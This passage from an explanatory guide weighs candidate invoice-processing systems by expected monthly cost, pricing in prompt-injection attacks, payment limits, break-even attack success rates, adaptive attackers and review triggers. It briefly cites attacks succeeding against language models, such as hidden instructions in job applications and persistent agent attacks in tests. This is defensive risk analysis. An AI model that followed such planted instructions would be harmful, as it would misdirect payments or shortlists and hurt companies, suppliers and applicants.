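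Changing the weight on resistance doesn't fix the problem. If resistance counts double, the rules win with 44 points. If the scores and other weights stay the same, no weight on resistance makes the hosted model win, even though it is the cheapest choice once the company limits payments, as shown below. The importance of resistance depends on how much a successful attack costs, which depends on the rest of the system. Adding weighted scores is valid only if the trade-off between two criteria doesn't depend on a third. According to the Government Analysis Function, a sign of trouble is a person who won't state a preference because "it depends", which is how anyone should answer when asked how much resistance matters in the invoice model.

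People also choose poor weights when they base them on how important a criterion sounds. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the Treasury's guide, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety should get little weight if all the cars are about equally safe, because it then does little to help the family choose between them. The supplement recommends swing weighting, which bases each criterion's weight on how much the difference between the worst and best options on that criterion matters.

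The way a team converts measurements into scores can distort the result too. One common method gives the worst candidate 0 and the best 100. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which deals with rankings of countries, notes that this can magnify small differences. Three models that read 97.0%, 97.1% and 97.2% of invoices correctly would score 0, 50 and 100.

Even careful weights may leave the result in doubt. In the supplement's worked example, Option A beats Option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and trimming two others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. (The example also raises one of C's scores from 40 to 80 between two steps without explanation. With the original score, C would have lost both times.)

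UK officials may use swing weighting to narrow a long list, but they have to compare the shortlist by costs and benefits. The Treasury recommends against simple weighting and scoring altogether.

### The expected monthly cost

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express a language model's faults in dollars. Their "price of error" is the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake, and they set similar prices for slow answers and refusals. On difficult maths questions, models that reason at length became the more economical choice once a mistake cost more than $0.01, or more than $10 if each minute of waiting cost $10. They conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available, because mistakes are likely to cost far more than computation.

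Their formula has room for other kinds of failure, but they include no term for attacks. With one added, the expected monthly cost of an invoice system is

$$\text{cost} = N e c + A p L + R.$$

Here $N$ is the number of invoices, $e$ is the share the system misreads, and $c$ is the cost of correcting each error. $A$ is the number of attacks, $p$ is the share that succeed, $L$ is the average loss from a successful attack, and $R$ is the running cost.

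Another example is a larger, British version of the invoice company, with invented figures. It receives 10,000 invoices and 20 attacks a month, pays £4 to correct an error, and loses £20,000 when an attack succeeds.

| | Rules and small classifier | Small self-hosted language model | Leading hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Attack success | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Cost of errors | £2,400 | £1,200 | £400 |
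| Cost of attacks | £400 | £40,000 | £4,000 |
| Running cost | £300 | £1,500 | £1,000 |
| Monthly total | £3,100 | £42,700 | £5,400 |

Without attackers, the hosted model would be the cheapest at £1,400, compared with £2,700 for each of the others, and Zellinger and Thomson's advice would hold. The 20 attacks make the simplest option the cheapest instead.

Business as usual, with clerks processing each invoice in four minutes at £20 an hour, would cost about £13,300 a month. That is much more than the rules or the hosted model, but less than a third as much as the small language model. A company that chose the small model for its accuracy and privacy would have done better to leave the work to its clerks.

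The company might not notice such a mistake quickly, because the hosted model's £4,000 for attacks is an average over many months with no loss and a few with a loss of £20,000 or more. The chance that all 20 attacks fail in a given month is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. Even a three-month trial would more likely than not end without a successful attack.

### The same models with a limit on payments

Suppose the company now pays only into accounts already in its supplier file, and a person must approve any new account. This costs £300 a month in staff time. A successful attack can still delay a payment or change its amount, but the average loss falls from £20,000 to £500.

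| | Rules and small classifier | Small self-hosted language model | Leading hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of errors | £2,400 | £1,200 | £400 |
| Cost of attacks | £10 | £1,000 | £100 |
| Running cost, including approvals | £600 | £1,800 | £1,300 |
| Monthly total | £3,010 | £4,000 | £1,800 |

The hosted model is now the cheapest by £1,210 a month, although it is no harder to fool than before. The team would have missed this if it had chosen a model first and added controls later, because it would already have rejected the hosted model. ETSI requires operators to consider the cost of each control and their own tolerance for risk. Here, that means pricing each candidate with the control included.

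With the rules, the limit saves only £90 a month, but skipping it would probably be a mistake. The 0.1% figure leaves out well-forged invoices, which get past all three candidates equally well. One successful forgery a month would add £20,000 to every column of the first table and only £500 to every column of the second. This doesn't change which model is cheapest, but it greatly strengthens the case for the limit.

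### How far the answer depends on guesses

The Treasury asks officials to calculate "switching values" for their preferred option. A switching value is how far a figure would have to move to change the decision. For the hosted model's attack success rate, the calculation starts with its advantage over the rules when nobody attacks. It saves £2,000 a month in errors and costs £700 more to run, so the advantage is £1,300. The two options cost the same when the hosted model's extra losses from attacks use up that amount:

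$$p_{\text{hosted}} = p_{\text{rules}} + \frac{£1{,}300}{A L}.$$

Without the limit, $AL$ is 20 × £20,000 = £400,000, so the break-even rate is 0.1% + 0.325%, or about 0.4%. With the limit, $AL$ is £10,000, and the break-even rate is 0.1% + 13%, or about 13%.

The same method works for the other guesses, changing one at a time.

| Guess | Value used | Hosted model beats the rules without the limit if | Hosted model beats the rules with the limit if |
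|---|---|---|---|
| Its attack success rate | 1% | below 0.4% | below 13% |
| Attacks a month | 20 | 7 or fewer | below about 290 |
| Cost of correcting an error | £4 | above £8.60 | above £1.58 |
| Its own running cost, before approvals | £1,000 | never | below £2,210 |
| Invoices a month | 10,000 | above 21,500 | above 3,950 |

Without the limit, the decision depends on figures the company hardly knows, such as whether 7 or 20 criminals will write next month. Adding the limit means most of the guesses could be badly wrong without changing the answer, though the number of invoices still matters. The smaller company described earlier, with 2,000 invoices a month, should stay with the rules if its other costs are the same, although a hosted model's bill would probably shrink with the volume.

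The small language model is a poor choice because, with the limit in place, it would cost £3,000 a month even if no attack ever succeeded. That is £10 less than the rules and far more than the hosted model, so hardening it further would waste money.

The limit also reduces how much testing the company needs. Suppose it attacks the hosted model 100 times and succeeds once. The true success rate could plausibly be from almost zero to about 5%. Without the limit, the break-even rate is 0.4%, which falls inside that range, so the test can't show whether the true rate is above or below it. The limit raises the break-even rate to 13%, well above the whole range.

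Changing one guess at a time can still miss a bad combination, so the Government Analysis Function advises changing several together once the most influential are known. People also tend to err in the same direction, which the Treasury calls optimism bias. It wants officials to correct for this, ideally using their organisation's past forecasting errors. If the company's last software project cost twice its estimate, the company should double the hosted model's £1,000. The total then rises to £2,800, still slightly less than the cost of the rules.

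Published benchmarks can also be too optimistic. *Cost-of-Pass* cautions that its results come from well-known problems and may make models look more cost-effective than they are. An error rate from a public benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on the company's own invoices.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes a fixed number of attacks each month and a fixed chance of success, but criminals choose targets that make them money. Without the limit, each email to the small language model earns an attacker £2,000 on average, so the number of emails is unlikely to stay at 20. If successes against the hosted model attracted 60 attacks a month instead, its total would rise from £5,400 to £13,400 without the limit, but only from £1,800 to £2,000 with it. The limit should also give criminals less reason to attack, because they would make less money.

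$A$ and $p$ must use the same unit, which matters when attackers are persistent. If $A$ counts emails, $p$ must be the success rate of a single attempt. If $A$ counts criminals who each keep trying, $p$ must be the share who eventually succeed, which can be much higher. In Google DeepMind's tests, described earlier, AI agents that kept trying broke 34% of the scenarios on the most resistant model. At that rate, twenty such campaigns a month would bring the hosted model's total to £5,100 even with the limit, and the rules would again be the better choice. The conditions of those tests probably make 34% too high for this system, but a break-even rate of 13% still leaves less margin than it first appears to.

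Failed attempts leave traces, which gives the company an advantage against a persistent attacker. David C expects attackers to have to refine their attacks, so he suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early warning. For example, the company should look more closely at a sender whose invoices fail the checks ten times in a week.

### Rare disasters

An average can also hide a loss that would ruin the company. Suppose that without the limit, one in 100 successful attacks redirects payments to dozens of suppliers and costs £1 million. The average loss per successful attack rises from £20,000 to £29,800, and the hosted model's monthly total rises from £5,400 to £7,360. The company might be able to bear that increase, but over five years it would have about an 11% chance of losing £1 million at least once. The monthly average is of little use if the company couldn't survive that loss.

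The Treasury warns that the usual ranges around an estimate often fail to capture such tail risks. A team can measure its decision makers' attitude to risk by asking which gambles they would accept, but few companies will want to do this for an invoice system. A simpler method is to make the largest tolerable loss one of the conditions. A strict finance director would then reject all three designs that lack the payment limit before anyone compared their costs.

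### Harm to other people

The £500 loss per attack includes only what the company itself pays. A small supplier whose payment arrives three weeks late may have to borrow to pay its staff. If that costs the supplier £2,000, and the company decides to count it, the total loss per attack is £2,500. The hosted model still costs less, at £2,200 compared with £3,050 for the rules, but its break-even attack rate falls from 13% to 2.7%.

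The Treasury requires officials to consider a proposal's effects on the whole of UK society. A private company has no such duty, and methods designed for companies tend to omit effects on outsiders. To estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payment of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, which they put at about one in 1,500. This gives $333, though they also give a figure of about $1,000 in the same passage. That may be a fair estimate of what an error costs the hospital, but it leaves out the harm to the other 1,499 patients.

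The gap between the company's loss and the total harm matters most when the person harmed has no contract with the company. A recruiter loses almost nothing when a rival applicant's hidden instructions push a good applicant off the shortlist, and the good applicant may never find out. If a team can't estimate such harm in money, it can calculate how large the harm would have to be to change the decision, then ask whether the real harm could plausibly be that large.

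### When to refuse every candidate

The cheapest candidate may still be unacceptable, most clearly when every candidate fails a condition and no affordable change to the design would help. In that case, the team should not relax the condition just because it has already spent three months on the project.

A team should also reject a model when clerks or existing software would be cheaper once the cost of attacks is included, as with the small language model without the payment limit. Clerks also make mistakes and fall for forged invoices, and leaving those losses out would bias the comparison against every model.

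A less obvious reason to refuse is that attacks would have to succeed too rarely for any test to verify. Suppose the company has no workable rules, can't limit payments, and would lose £1 million from each successful attack. If nobody could fool its clerks, the hosted model would be cheaper than them only if less than about 0.06% of attacks succeeded. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need around 5,000 independent attempts without a success. Even then, attackers with better methods could succeed more often than the testers did, so no realistic test could justify the purchase.

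NCSC and CISA advise treating AI security risks as critical if a compromise could cause physical or reputational damage, a significant loss of business operations, a leak of confidential information or legal consequences. A great many systems, including this one, have risks that meet this definition, so a team can't reject them all. But a critical risk is a good reason to have a senior manager, rather than the project team, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

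The project can continue even if the company decides against a language model. The company could split the invoices between rules and clerks, or use a language model only to sort mail into folders. It should work out the cost of the smaller project separately, because that project would have smaller benefits as well as lower risks.

### The written record

The Treasury asks officials to explain each rating in a brief paragraph giving the evidence, assumptions and sources. The record for the invoice system could fit on two pages. It would list the candidates and the reason for each rejection, the figures in the calculation and their sources, the break-even rates, and the remaining risks. It should also name the person responsible for the model, since the NCSC wants every model to have an owner.

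Recording the reasons matters because the people who made the decision will forget them or leave. Two years later, a new manager may find approving new accounts tedious and remove that step. The record would show that the hosted model was the right choice only because of the approval step, and that removing it would raise the expected cost from £1,800 to £5,400 a month.

A scheduled review lets a team account for slow changes, such as falling prices and better attacks. Six months seems a reasonable interval for a hosted language model, though some events should reopen the decision sooner.

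| Event | What to do again |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces or retires the model | Security tests, then the cost calculation |
| Someone adds a tool, changes a setting or loosens the payment limit | Threat model and conditions |
| A retest finds an attack success rate above 5% | Cost calculation |
| Attacks exceed 100 a month | Cost calculation, and a search for the cause |
| An attack succeeds or nearly succeeds | The whole procedure |
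| Invoices fall below 5,000 a month | Cost calculation |

The second row follows ETSI, which requires teams to address the security risks of any new or changed setting. The numerical triggers come from the break-even table, with a margin so that the company has time to act before the answer changes, but they work only if somebody measures the figures. For models that keep learning in use, the NCSC similarly suggests that a person check the model when a tracked measure changes by a large enough amount. The company could do the same with the weekly error rate.

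When an event reopens the decision, the company should ignore money it has already spent. If it paid £40,000 to connect the hosted model to its accounts, that money is gone whichever option it picks next. The company should include the cost of moving to another system, and estimate that cost before signing the first contract, while it can still negotiate the terms for leaving.
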